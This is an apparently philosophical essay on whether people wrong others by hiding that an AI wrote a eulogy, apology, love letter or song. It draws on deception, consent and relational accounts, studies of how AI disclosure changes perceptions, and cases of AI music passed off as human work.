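Danaher thinks the ordinary rules against deceiving people about the outside world apply equally to robots and humans, but Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet a stricter standard than we apply to one another. We tolerate a lawyer who claims to be confident that the jury will find her client innocent, and advertisements that mention only a car's good points. Such mild deceptions do limited damage because we expect them and people are roughly equal in their ability to persuade. But an AI could produce them in enormous numbers and perhaps with much greater skill.

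Tarsney therefore defines deception by its effect on the person addressed. A statement is deceptive about some question if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the available relevant information and enough time to think. Suppose a listener is 80% sure that people made the song, but would be only 10% sure if she had seen everything publicly known about the band. Reading the invented biography raises her confidence to 99%, which is further from 10%. The biography is therefore deceptive, whatever the AI or the biography's author intended.

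Tarsney's definition is weak on hidden origins because by "available" information Tarsney means information available to humanity as a whole, such as material on the public internet. Only the friend knows how she wrote the eulogy. Even if the mourner saw every public record and thought about it for a month, he might still believe that the words were hers. Her reading it would then not count as deceptive, and the definition would not cover any perfectly kept secret.

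Tarsney's practical proposals would help with this. He wants AI-generated content to carry a record of the model, the prompt and the full unedited output, perhaps through a QR code. That is a sensible demand to make of a studio or a support service that reaches thousands of people, since his worry about scale applies to both. A QR code seems out of place on an order of service, and the friend used the AI only once.

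### Ghostwriters, greeting cards and spell-checkers

When an aunt sends a birthday card, nobody thinks she wrote the verse inside. Her niece understands that she chose and signed the card, so the niece has no false belief and premise 1 fails. Similarly, a servant who says "Madam is not at home" doesn't deceive a caller who knows this is a polite way of saying that Madam won't see anyone. Two experienced negotiators may each say "That is the highest I can go" without expecting the other to believe it.

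Even if undisclosed AI use became common, that alone would not turn a personal letter into something like a greeting card. In Dougherty's discussion of expected fraud, the regulars at a bar where nobody ever tells the truth aren't deceived by the lies there. But when a kind of fraud is merely widespread, its victims have not agreed to it. Dougherty says that impersonating someone's spouse would be no better if it happened all the time.

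A convention can excuse the presenter if the recipient shares it, but a practice being common doesn't excuse the presenter when the recipient believes the presenter hasn't followed it. A mourner may have read that half of all eulogies come from chatbots and still believe that his mother's oldest friend wrote the one she delivered. If a chatbot wrote it, his belief is false and the friend is still sustaining it. But how common the practice is may make his belief careless, and then it is less obvious that he is entitled to rely on it.

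Ghostwriting is a harder comparison, because many readers do believe that celebrities write their own memoirs. American law does not punish authors for keeping a ghostwriter secret. In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, Noti-Victor (2025) argues that hiding an AI author is different. Noti-Victor sees reading as a kind of dialogue that depends on the humanity author and reader share, and that contributes to empathy and to people's sense of who they are. On this view, when AI authorship is hidden, readers can't decide on what terms to engage with the work, and art becomes mere entertainment.

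This may explain why the listener would be less upset to learn that a session songwriter had written the song than that an AI had. It explains much less about the mourner, who would have been just as mistaken if the friend had hired a professional. A reader who bought a memoir to learn how a particular singer thinks is in the same position. For these people, secret ghostwriting looks like a wrong we have grown used to, and the law's tolerance of it is weak evidence that they have no complaint.

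### Kind lies

The friend wanted to comfort the mourner. Danaher describes an example from Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell in which someone asks what you thought of their poem and you reply that they must have put a lot of work into it. Isaac and Bridewell think such evasions fall within the norms of polite conversation. They also think outright deception can be acceptable when it serves a greater good, and most people would accept this in the case of someone who lied to the Nazi authorities to protect Jews hiding in the basement.

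A kind lie can be defended as unobjectionable, or as objectionable but justified. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, thought that a person who comforts a sick friend with a falsehood doesn't wrong him, or even lie to him in the strict sense, because we may presume that he consents to what benefits him. In the eulogy case, Sahebi and Montefiore say that the friend may have been permitted to use AI and keep quiet about it if she was too overcome with grief to write anything in time, but that this was still an objectionable kind of deception. Dougherty notes that many theorists of rights think a person whose right is outweighed is still owed something, such as an apology. On that view, the friend should perhaps tell the mourner about the AI a few months after the funeral.

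Presumed consent is risky when the presenter doesn't know the recipient. The help-seeker might be grateful that the service left off the AI label, or she might be furious. Participants in experiments by Wenger and colleagues differed over whom they wanted to hear from, so a manager who presumes that every student would accept the secret is bound to be wrong about many of them. Tarsney objects to AI systems that deceive people for their own good, because whoever builds them has to decide which beliefs are good for everyone else. A manager who hides the AI because students are calmer not knowing is making that decision for them. The manager could instead ask students when they sign up, although agreeing in advance not to know raises other problems.

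### Deal-breakers

Premise 4, that the presenter takes a choice away from the recipient, resembles an argument that Dougherty makes about sex. He argues that it is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without their valid consent, and that you don't have that consent if you conceal a deal-breaker, a fact that would have made them refuse. On his view, you seriously wrong them even if they never find out and suffer no harm. He therefore rejects the common view that it is only a minor wrong to get someone to have sex with you by lying about your job, your natural hair colour or your feelings.

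Dougherty defends the claim about consent with cases that don't involve sex. You tell a friend that she may dye your hair chestnut brown, and she uses pink dye that she has passed off as brown. You gave permission for brown hair, so you didn't consent to pink. In another case, Aisha knows that you loathe Chihuahuas, tells you that her dog is a Great Dane and borrows your key. She can't defend herself by saying that you agreed to let in her dog. The same holds if she isn't sure how you feel about Chihuahuas and lies just in case. Because she lied to avoid a possible refusal, she can't claim your permission if you would have refused.

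This last version describes many people who hide AI use, since they rarely know what a particular recipient would have done if told. If the service hid the AI in case some students would stop writing, it can't count messages from the students who would have stopped as freely given. But students who would have written anyway made the same choice they would have made with full information, and on Dougherty's view the deception leaves their consent intact.

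One objection to Dougherty's theory is that it makes innocent people wrongdoers. In one example, Candace stores antique skis in Courtney's basement, and neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney didn't validly consent, but says that Candace's justified ignorance fully excuses her. The manager with the software fault could offer the same excuse if the fault was hard to detect.

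Jubb (2017), in *Consent and deception*, objects that the theory would also apply outside sex. Any deception about a deal-breaker would then invalidate consent, which is troubling because small deceptions do so much to keep social life running smoothly. Jubb thinks some deceptions are more serious than others, in sex and elsewhere, and that the serious ones may be wrong partly for reasons unrelated to consent. Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, offer a third view, that the victim's consent is valid but does not cover the act that took place. They use conventions about what words mean to decide what the consent covers, so secretly removing a condom is a violation but a white lie isn't. For the eulogy, the question would be what people normally mean when they ask an old friend to "say a few words".

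### Preferences that deserve no respect

Presenters usually know that an AI origin matters to people. Marvel Studios' 2023 series *Secret Invasion* opened with credits that used AI-generated images. According to Noti-Victor, most viewers saw nothing unusual in them until the director mentioned the AI, which caused an outcry. Companies that have seen such a reaction have a financial reason not to disclose their use of AI, and if they stay silent for that reason, they know that their customers care.

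But people can care about an origin for bad reasons. Mary Ann Evans published *Adam Bede* in 1859 under the name George Eliot. Imagine a reader who enjoys only novels by men and loves the book. The pen name gave him a false belief about its author, Evans had good reason to expect that some readers would care, and he would not have opened the book if he had known that a woman wrote it. If that is enough to wrong someone, Evans wronged him, which is hard to believe.

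One reply is that a contemptible preference creates no entitlement. Dougherty rejects this reply in the case of sex. He argues that a racist who sleeps only with people of his own race has an abhorrent reason but has still consented only to sex with them, and that we have to respect people's wills "as they actually are, not as they ought to be". Dougherty is right about sex, because nobody needs a good reason to refuse it. But his argument doesn't help the reader of *Adam Bede*, because Evans did nothing to his body or property that required his permission. He chose to read a novel, and his complaint has to be that she owed him the truth about being a woman.

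If we apply Healey's approach to the unnoticed napper, we ask which rules people could reasonably reject. A woman in 1859 could reasonably reject a rule that made her reveal her sex to readers who would use it to dismiss her work. An AI has no comparable interest in avoiding prejudice if it has no interests at all, but some people who use AI do. A man who has struggled to write since a stroke might fear that his daughter will think less of a birthday letter if she knows AI helped him write it, and the label experiments suggest that he has reason to worry. His interest counts for something, though he could explain to his daughter why he needed help.

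The reasons behind the preferences also differ. The reader who despises novels by women got everything he could sensibly want from a novelist in *Adam Bede*, but would have rejected it had he known a woman wrote it. The listener may have wanted a song by somebody who has lost a brother, and she didn't get one. But if she has no interest in the songwriter's life and simply despises anything made by a machine, she is closer to that reader. The evidence suggests that some of the label effect comes from listeners like this, and a presenter can't tell them from the others.

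Dougherty's solution for unusual preferences is that the person who has one may need to disclose it, so a man who will sleep only with Pisceans may have to say so rather than expect everyone he meets to mention their star sign. Likewise, a listener who objects to songs mixed on a computer should ask. But the wish for a human correspondent is so common that the support service should raise the subject itself. Once someone asks directly whether a person wrote the reply, a false answer wrongs her as lies ordinarily do, however unusual her preference.

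### Consent to being moved

Dougherty's argument depends on rights over our bodies and property, which others may touch or use only with our permission. We have no such right over our feelings. A busker who makes you cry without asking doesn't wrong you. If the friend needed no permission to move the mourner, she can't have wronged him by moving him without valid permission.

The argument does extend to cases where the deceiver gets something that only the recipient can give. The help-seeker described the worst night of her life because she thought a volunteer would read about it. She agreed to let a person know these things, but the service passed them to a machine, much as Aisha brought in a dog that you hadn't agreed to. The chat user may have sent intimate photographs as well as secrets. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* begins with a similar case about a whole relationship. Ana Margarita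 Martinez, who lived in Florida, married a man she believed was a fellow Cuban dissident. He vanished and then appeared on television in Havana as a spy, and she sued the Cuban government for non-consensual sex. Unlike the chat user, she was dealing with a real person, though she was wrong about who he was.

The listener gave up a few minutes and perhaps a fraction of a penny in royalties. Dougherty holds that the seriousness of violating a right depends on how much it matters to us to control that part of life, which is why trespassing on a lawn is a smaller wrong than trespassing on a body. On this view, the wrong to the listener is small even if AI was a deal-breaker for her. It stays small even if the liar makes a large profit by taking a few minutes from each of a million people.

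The mourner gave almost nothing before the eulogy, since he would have been at the funeral anyway. But suppose the words touched him so much that he gave the friend his mother's ring afterwards, which he would not have done had he known an AI wrote them. The friend would then have the ring because of a false belief that she had not corrected, and she should probably tell him and offer it back. If he gave her only a hug, an argument about consent has little to apply to, and his complaint is only that she let him believe something untrue about a matter he cared about. If she had told him at the church door that an AI had written the eulogy, he would have had no false belief, though he might still have thought that after forty years of friendship she owed his mother a few words of her own.

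## The relational account: words and acts owed in person

On the relational account, some acts are owed in person, and handing them to an AI leaves them undone. A mourner who thinks the friend owed it to his mother to write a few words herself believes in a duty of this kind, which the friend couldn't fulfill just by being honest about using AI.

Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, develops this idea through an invented couple, Jamie and Kia, who are arguing by text message. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reads over its replies and sends them to her. The replies are better than anything Jamie could have written, but they match what Jamie means. They win Kia over, and the argument ends.

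Battisti expects many readers to feel that Jamie did something wrong, and he considers three explanations before giving his own.

Battisti accepts that Kia may be unhappy partly because Jamie didn't tell her about ChatGPT, but he thinks she could still be unhappy if Jamie had told her. He compares Jamie to a student who uses a cheat sheet in an exam. The student hides the sheet because using it is wrong, and using it would be just as wrong if he laid it openly on the desk.

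Laziness and a lack of commitment are two possible explanations of why Jamie wrongs Kia by using ChatGPT. Battisti replies that some people make up after an argument with almost no effort, and nobody thinks they wrong their partners. Someone who usually walks away from arguments might also turn to ChatGPT precisely because they don't want to lose their partner. These replies show only that Jamie could wrong Kia without being lazy or uncommitted, and plenty of people who paste in an apology are probably both.

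The version in which Jamie tells Kia is the key test for the relational account. If Kia still has a complaint, it can't be about a false belief, because she no longer has one. But she might be unhappy without having a complaint, just as she might be unhappy that Jamie apologised by text instead of coming round. Battisti therefore needs a reason to think Jamie owed Kia something the messages didn't provide.

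### Duties that nobody else can carry out

Suppose you have agreed with your partner to mow the lawn, but you are bad at it. If you pay a gardener to do it, you have kept the agreement, and your partner has a better lawn. Now suppose her sister dies. You are bad at comforting people too, so you pay a psychologist to console her. The psychologist may do it better than you would, but your partner wanted comfort from you, and you haven't given it.

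Battisti calls the duty to mow the lawn outcome-based, because all that matters is that someone does it well, and the duty to console authenticity-based, because the value of consolation depends on who gives it. He thinks authenticity-based duties arise because we choose a partner for who they are, and the intimacy and trust that follow are between those two people. Which kind a duty is depends on what a couple can reasonably expect of each other. Some couples see the weekly shopping as a chore anyone could do, while others see it as something they do together.

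Philosophers usually take authenticity to mean being true to yourself. Battisti thinks this is little use in a relationship, because your partner can't see your true self and so can't demand that you live up to it. He proposes second-person authenticity, which the other person in the relationship judges. It has two conditions:

1. The person performs the act themselves, including the thinking and feeling that it takes.
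2. The act is consistent with the character they have shown in the relationship.

Jamie fails the second condition, because Jamie couldn't have written those messages. Battisti then imagines that Jamie uploads every conversation with Kia, so that ChatGPT can imitate Jamie's way of writing. The messages now sound like Jamie, but Jamie still hasn't thought about what to say or how to put it.

The second condition is doubtful on its own. If Jamie stayed up all night and wrote Kia a far better apology than any they had given her before, Kia would have nothing to complain about. Battisti allows for change. In his example, Anthony, a shy man, takes acting classes and becomes more outgoing. His partner can still recognise him, either because he changes gradually or because she understands why he wanted to change. But once we allow such change, almost any apology that Jamie had really worked out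 would meet the second condition, so the first condition decides most cases.

The sensible standard is whether Kia would judge the messages authentic if she knew how Jamie had produced them. She doesn't know about ChatGPT, so she would happily call them authentic now, and Battisti accepts that a partner can get this wrong.

Concealment then makes matters worse by leaving Kia with no reason to ask for the proper apology she is still owed, which the deception account doesn't bring out. If Jamie tells her about ChatGPT, she can ask for one. If Jamie keeps quiet, she thinks the matter is settled, like a lender wrongly convinced that a loan has been repaid.

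### Apologies, condolences, vows and love letters

The sender of a personal message might owe the recipient a true feeling, their own words, or some time and thought. Which of these matters most depends on the kind of message.

*Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, lists twelve features that the philosopher Nick Smith finds in the weightiest kind of apology. Among other things, the person apologising acknowledges the facts, accepts the blame, identifies the moral principles they broke, promises to change and feels sorrow or guilt. None of the twelve requires original wording, so Jamie could satisfy most of them with ChatGPT's sentences, provided Jamie understood and meant them. Battisti is stricter and thinks Jamie must feel sincere remorse and also bear the burden of making the apology.

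Suppose Kia rings an hour later and asks what Jamie is sorry for. If Jamie had thought it through, they could answer, though in clumsier words. If they had only approved ChatGPT's version, they might have to scroll up and reread it. Battisti would say that Jamie hasn't properly apologised in either case, but this seems too harsh when Jamie can answer. Jamie mainly owes it to Kia to understand what they did to her. People usually reach that understanding by writing the apology, but they can reach it in other ways.

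Original wording matters even less in a condolence. Millions of people have written "I'm so sorry for your loss", and the bereaved rarely mind. Weirich (2023), in *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, discusses a letter that Vanderbilt University sent its students after a shooting at Michigan State University. Many people were upset to learn that ChatGPT had written it, and the administration apologised. Weirich points out that the letter was neither insincere nor badly worded, and that a member of staff would normally have drafted it from similar letters. She thinks an act of care was missing, because working out how to express care for a community is itself a way of caring for it, just as writing a thank-you note is a way of appreciating someone.

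This seems right about friends. It is less clear that a university administration owes each student that kind of attention.

A eulogy requires more than a condolence because it is about one particular person. The mourner's friend had forty years of memories of his mother, but ChatGPT had only what the friend typed in. He received a good deal of what his friend had to give if she typed in a page of stories and the AI put them in order, but very little if she typed in only a name, an age and "loved gardening".

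It is also uncertain whether she owed him the eulogy. If he asked her to speak and she agreed, she took on a duty to him. If she offered, her duty may have been mainly to his mother. In that case he could be disappointed on his mother's behalf without being wronged himself, at least on the relational account.

Couples have recited the same wedding vows for centuries, and the promises bind them although neither person wrote the words. But if two people agree to write their own vows, each has promised to write something for the other. The University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* mentions a newlywed who posted on Reddit that she was deeply hurt to discover that her partner had used ChatGPT for his vows. The marriage is still valid, but her husband did not write the vows himself. Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB told the Associated Press that people should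 ask themselves whether they would be comfortable telling their partner they had used AI for their vows, and not use it if the answer is no. This is good advice for people with a conscience, but someone who feels no shame about using AI would pass the test.

Love letters are the hardest messages to delegate. Weirich imagines someone who writes a love letter, breaks up with the recipient and later sends the same letter to somebody new. The words are his own, he spent time on them, and he may well feel everything the letter describes. The new partner would still be annoyed, because he didn't have her in mind when he wrote it. So authorship, effort and sincere feeling together aren't enough if he directed them at someone else. A man who gives ChatGPT a page of details about his girlfriend has at least thought about her while typing them.

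### How people judge the sender

People who learn that someone used AI for a personal message revise their opinion of that person as well as of the message. In two experiments with 399 people in total, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues studied how these opinions change (*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, 2025).

In the first, 119 participants imagined working on a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. The event went badly, and John sent them a text that either apologised or blamed them. For half of the participants, the text ended with a line saying that AI had helped to write parts of it. They rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers turned the two ratings into a score:

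warm rating ÷ (warm rating + cold rating)

If a participant gave 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, the score would be 6/8, or 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the message gives no clue whether John is warm or cold. The apology averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, so the label removed everything the apology had shown about him. The blaming text went from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, but that change was not statistically significant.

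In the second experiment, 280 people rated John's warmth on a seven-point scale, and the researchers added a thank-you message and a boast.

| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem less warm when he thanked or apologised, but had no significant effect when he boasted or blamed. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people treat the message, whether kind or unkind, as weaker evidence about the sender, and don't take AI use as proof that he is cold. When the researchers asked why John had used AI, about half of the 145 explanations were that he needed help finding the right words, and only 9 were that he didn't care about the other person.

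GPT-4 had generated all of John's messages, including the unlabelled ones. Participants who saw an unlabelled apology therefore gave John full credit for it, as Kia does with Jamie. Kia infers much more from the messages than she reasonably can.

Scott Claessens and two colleagues ran six preregistered studies with 3,935 British participants. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, participants saw people who used AI for personal messages as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when those people finished the task themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and were honest about it. Participants reacted most strongly to love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and minded much less about computer code or a daily schedule. Ratings for the personal tasks fell even in what the University of Guelph describes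 as a "best-case" version, in which the person used AI only for ideas and feedback and was completely open about it.

On the relational account, we would expect ratings to drop even with full openness, as they did. However, the participants were judging AI users in general, not their own partners. Someone judging a partner of ten years has plenty of other evidence to judge by.

Senders themselves can also feel guilty about using AI. Givi, Kirk and Hass (2026), in *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous*, ran five experiments in which people imagined sending messages to loved ones. Participants felt this guilt about AI-written messages but not about greeting cards with a printed verse. They felt as guilty when a friend had secretly written the message as when an AI had. The guilt was weaker if the recipient was only an acquaintance or the message never arrived.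 Hass (2026), in *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI*, attributes the guilt to a feeling of having been dishonest. She told the Associated Press that previous experience with AI made no difference to how guilty people felt.

These findings fit the deception account better. If people always owed their loved ones their own words, buying a card should make them feel at least slightly guilty. But Claessens's participants thought less even of people who hadn't deceived anyone. Senders may worry more about the lie because they already know whether they care about the recipient, while the recipient has to work that out from the message.

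### Sincere feelings in borrowed words

Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, studied 131 public accounts of AI in romantic relationships, mostly from Reddit, videos and magazines. They distinguish having a feeling from putting it into words that a partner can take in, which they call articulation labor, and only the labor is easy to delegate.

Many of the people who used AI thought their words were sincere because the feelings behind them were. One wrote that "The feelings are mine" and that the wording only helped to get them across. Others thought that an apology written by AI didn't come from the person at all. Recipients tended to agree with them, especially when they had found out by accident. One woman discovered that ChatGPT had written every card and apology her husband had given her for several months. But the most popular reply to her post objected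 mainly to the lying.

Some recipients were glad. Another wife was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but it led to difficult conversations they needed to have, and she decided he cared. Bad reactions to disclosure far outnumbered good ones in the collection, although Wang and Luppi searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which probably turned up more complaints than praise.

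The interviews in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) point the other way. Most participants saw another person's use of AI as a sign of real effort, and only a few thought it was a shortcut. One, Kelly, almost cried when she found out that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. All the participants used AI for such advice themselves, so they may have been unusually forgiving. Kelly's mother also seems to have wanted help understanding her daughter, which Battisti doesn't object to. He thinks talking through your feelings with ChatGPT before you face your partner is like confiding in a friend.

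Feelings can't always be clearly separated from their wording. One Reddit user couldn't tell whether they were angry or hurt until they began typing to ChatGPT and it asked them a question. If the conversation helps shape the feeling, it is harder to say that the AI supplied only the words. But friends also help us work out what we feel, and we don't conclude that the feeling belongs to them.

### Is effort only a signal?

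Claessens's explanation that effort shows investment in a relationship suggests a sceptical view of Battisti's account. Effort is good evidence of affection because it is hard to fake. If Jamie does love Kia, the borrowed apology leads Kia to a true conclusion through false evidence. A sceptic can agree that this is deceptive but deny that Jamie has left anything undone, since Kia lacks only some evidence for what she rightly believes.

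This view fits some messages well. A thank-you note to a great-aunt may be little more than a sign of gratitude, and if the gratitude is real, a note from ChatGPT does nearly everything it needs to. The view doesn't fit consolation. Visiting a friend in hospital shows that you care about her, but even if she were already certain of that, she would still want you to come. Likewise, the woman whose sister has died doesn't need proof that her partner cares, but she does want him to sit with her.

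There is some indirect evidence that people value creative work for more than the effort behind it. In *Made in the Image of the Creator* (2026), people felt less love for work they had made with AI than for work they had made alone, and found it less authentic. Both differences remained after the researchers controlled for effort, but the difference in perceived quality disappeared. These people were judging their own work, however, and recipients might judge it differently.

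Some effort is also worth removing. *PeerPen* (2026) presents an AI tool that helps people write supportive messages in online mental health communities. The paper distinguishes the struggle to find a first sentence, which can stop people from writing at all, from the attention that is part of what makes a message supportive. Kia gains nothing if Jamie spends an hour staring at a blank screen, but she does gain something if Jamie spends ten minutes thinking about why she was upset.

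### People who find words difficult

A duty to use your own words would be hard on people with dyslexia, people writing in a second language and anyone who freezes when talking about feelings. Claessens and the artist Olivia Tai both told the Associated Press that AI could be justified for people with learning disabilities or for couples without a shared native language. Weirich adds that some neurodivergent people find openly acknowledged social scripts easier to use, so a rule against formulas would disadvantage them.

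Battisti agrees that translation is acceptable, and thinks AI can even strengthen the relationship of a couple who have to argue across a language barrier. He discloses at the end of his article that he used ChatGPT to check his English.

The case is harder when the AI contributes more than spelling. In *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, Lavazza (2025) argues that AI can support authenticity if people use it reflectively and share the authorship. In Lavazza's version of the story, Jamie refines the prompt and edits the result until it seems right, finding words for Kia that Jamie would never have found alone. Lavazza also draws on Kant, for whom an act has moral worth when a person does it because they recognise it as their duty. On this view, Jamie deserves some credit for using ChatGPT if the motive is a sense of duty to make things right.

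Battisti (2025), in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, replies that Jamie may use ChatGPT to proofread the apology but not to co-write it. ChatGPT can correct typos or point out a sentence that Kia might misread. If it co-writes the apology, Kia can't tell which parts came from Jamie, or whether the relationship could survive without outside help. At best she can postpone her verdict and see whether Jamie learns to apologise. Battisti also notes that Kant thought we are obliged to do only what we can do, so Jamie owes no more than a clumsy apology if that is all Jamie can manage.

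That is generous to people who struggle with words, because it means they haven't failed anyone by writing badly. But the line between proofreader and co-author is less firm than Battisti suggests. Jamie could show Kia the prompts and drafts, so she would know who had written what. The people who tried PeerPen felt that a message was their own if they had initiated and directed the writing, however much of the text the AI supplied. By that measure, a man with severe dyslexia has written his wife a letter if he tells an AI exactly what he wants to say to her and has the draft read back to him until it's right.

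Battisti mentions naturally fluent apologisers to show that effort isn't what counts. Someone who quickly finds the right words and means them has done all that his partner could ask. But some fluent people use the same charming apology on everyone they let down. Such a man hasn't thought about this partner or what he did to her, so he fails Battisti's first condition even without using AI.

### Unreasonable partners

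If Kia is the judge, she may ask for too much, for example by holding Jamie to a romantic idea of a poet or by regarding the use of a spell-checker as a betrayal. Battisti replies that Jamie only has to be consistent with how Jamie has actually behaved, not with Kia's fantasy, and that duties between partners depend on what they can reasonably expect of each other.

This rules out the fantasy and the spell-checker, but people don't yet agree on what it's reasonable to expect about AI. One person may think it obvious that a birthday message should be written without AI, while another sees no difference between asking ChatGPT and asking a sister, and neither view is absurd. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study of 261 readers, found that disclosing AI authorship harmed perceptions less among readers who knew more about AI, so two partners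 may well have different expectations.

Couples can settle this by talking about it. One pair in Wang and Luppi's collection kept having the same argument about chores, so they asked ChatGPT, in voice mode, to translate each of them to the other. The woman found it helpful because neither of them "had to be the bad guy". If they later apologised to each other in words ChatGPT had suggested, it seems unlikely that either could complain.

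People who have never met can't make such an arrangement. The listener crying in her car had no understanding with the folk band about who would write its songs, and the band owed her no apology, vow or letter.

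## AI-made art presented as human work

The person who invented the folk band did something close to forgery, because they gave the songs a false history. Van Meegeren misled people about who had painted *Emmaus*, and the band's inventor misled them about whether anybody had written or sung the songs at all. But Van Meegeren also wronged Vermeer, by trading on his name and leaving people with a false idea of him. The band's inventor wronged no musician in this way, since the songs don't copy anything and no real musician's name is on them.

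The visitor who wept over the painting of two men at supper was wrong about when it was painted, but she was right to suppose that a painter had thought about their faces. The woman listening to the song in the car is making a larger mistake if an AI produced the words, the tune and the voice, because no person wrote or sang it.

Other AI songs are closer to ordinary forgery. In 2025 the dance act Haven released "I Run", with a vocal that sounded like the singer Jorja Smith. According to Music Is To Blame's *Ayo Technology* (2026), they denied trying to imitate her while using her name as a tag in their promotion, and the big streaming services soon removed the song. After the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk, people uploaded AI-generated tribute songs to YouTube under the names of Ed Sheeran and Justin Bieber. PolitiFact looked at 24 such videos and found comments like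 "Thank you, Justin", although nearly all the videos carried a notice about synthetic content. Smith, Sheeran and Bieber have their own grounds for objecting to such songs. When the singer is invented, only the audience's objections remain.

### Eddie Dalton and Jacub

Eddie Dalton, a grey-haired soul singer who had a hit with "Another Day Old" in the spring of 2026, does not exist. The Washington Times (2026) reported that AI had produced the voice, the songs and the videos, and that most of the people praising him on YouTube seemed not to know. The song spent nearly a week at number one on iTunes. Complete Music Update's *Eddie Dalton's actually quite modest chart success sparks further debate* explained that it reached number two on one of the lesser official UK charts, which some British newspapers had called "the official UK singles chart".

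Dallas Little, a content creator from South Carolina who runs several invented acts, created Dalton. When Showbiz411 (2026) reached him, he denied misleading people.

One of Dalton's admirers was an 81-year-old man in the American Midwest, whose child wrote about him in Nautilus' *AI Music vs. My Parents* (2026). He rocked on his porch to the song and enjoyed its words about the pains and pleasures of growing old. He and his wife were not big music fans, but they had been sending the song to their friends. When they learned that Dalton was an AI creation, they seemed "deflated, bamboozled".

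In January 2026 a folk-pop song by Jacub, an unknown artist, reached number one on Spotify's Swedish chart. Its Swedish title means "I know, you are not mine". The journalist Emanuel Karlsten looked up its registration with the country's music rights organisation and found five authors, four of them connected with Stellar, a Danish music publisher. The body that compiles Sweden's official chart kept the song off because it excludes songs that are mainly AI-generated. Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden's Official Charts* quotes Stellar's reply, in which the team said that they had spent many late nights on the music, that they had not just "pressed a button", and that the feelings in it were real "because they come from real people".

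A third singer, Sienna Rose, had three songs in Spotify's Viral Top 50 that same month. The streaming service Deezer said its software had flagged many of her recordings as computer-generated, according to FBC News' *The mysterious singer with millions of streams* (2026), a republished BBC report. She had released at least 45 tracks in about ten weeks and had never played a concert. The BBC allowed that she might be a real person who avoids publicity, in which case the suspicion must be very painful for her. RouteNote (2026) put her monthly audience at around 438,000 in September, down from nearly three million in January, though some listeners may have left out of boredom.

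One listener thought Rose's music wasn't bad but agreed with a remark that "once you know then it sounds soulless". This listener seems to believe both that the songs sound exactly as they did, which for Koestler would settle the matter, and that they have lost something. Those claims are hard to combine. Philosophers call a pair of well-supported claims that contradict each other an antinomy, and the philosopher Joseph Moore applies the word to AI art in the title of *The antinomy of artificial art* (2025).

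In *There's no such thing as AI art*, Derek Matravers separates two things people get from art. If we look at a painting only for its beauty, it might not matter who made it. But art also connects us to another mind, and a human artist stakes something on each decision, which an AI does not. On this view, Rose's songs are as pretty as ever, but the listener no longer hears anybody in them. This leaves open why it should matter whether anybody is there.

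### What a human maker adds

In *Synthetic Disenchantment*, on the Blog of the APA, University of Toronto philosopher Julia Minarik asks what we should think of two canvases that nobody could tell apart. Her example adapts Arthur Danto's thought experiment about identical red squares. A curator tells you that a person made one canvas, RedH, and an image generator made the other, RedAI. Minarik values RedAI less as soon as she knows its origin, and she wants to show that this isn't just prejudice.

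She argues that when we call a work creative, we are praising something its maker did. The maker tried a new direction because they had some insight that it would lead somewhere, and wasn't merely following instructions or acting at random. We rarely see this happen, so we reconstruct it from the result, often by thinking about how we would have made the thing ourselves. A good forgery leads us to reconstruct the wrong process, and so does an AI picture that we take for a person's. Dutton's account of achievement in art is similar.

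Minarik doesn't deny that an AI can be creative, but she thinks its creative work is worth less to us. One of her two reasons is that it teaches us less about what we could do. She generated an image of a faded Polaroid and worked out how a person would have made one like it. You would need an old camera and the right film, cold weather to turn the colours blue-green, and a bend in the print to damage the corner. Someone who understands this can follow the photographer's choices and try them. An image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, which a person can't copy.

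Her second reason is that creation is something people do together. Someone finds a thing worth having and shows it to the rest of us, and we share the finder's pleasure as well as the thing. Current AI takes no pleasure in what it produces, so it cannot share any. Minarik allows that this might change if we came to treat AI systems as members of the community.

The first reason doesn't apply well to the woman in the car, who wasn't listening for songwriting tips, or to the red canvases, since most people already know how to paint a canvas red. The second reason is better, because she took the song as something a person had understood about grief and passed on. But a sceptic can point out that Dallas Little is a person too. He thought a song about growing old was worth sharing, and many people agreed.

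The philosopher Jimmy Alfonso Licon, writing in Art Style's *AI and Future Creativity Politics* (2026), begins with the evolutionary question of why people in every known society make art, even though it takes time and energy and brings in no food. Licon draws on Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, who explain art as a costly signal. Male bowerbirds build elaborate decorated structures that they don't live in, which shows females that they have energy to spare. A singer who gets through a difficult passage likewise shows skill and persistence, and the signal is reliable because it is hard to fake. This would explain why people pay far more to see a play than a film, even though a film director can retake a scene until it's perfect. AI makes impressive results easy to produce, so we can no longer learn much from them about the person who presents them.

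Licon combines this with what he calls thickness theory, on which a work's origin is part of what the work is. Levinson holds something similar about music. Licon says that people offered a choice between a perfect replica of the *Mona Lisa* and the ashes of the original would often choose the ashes, even though the painting could no longer be seen. He expects AI to strengthen such preferences, because attractive works will be abundant but a work's history can't be copied.

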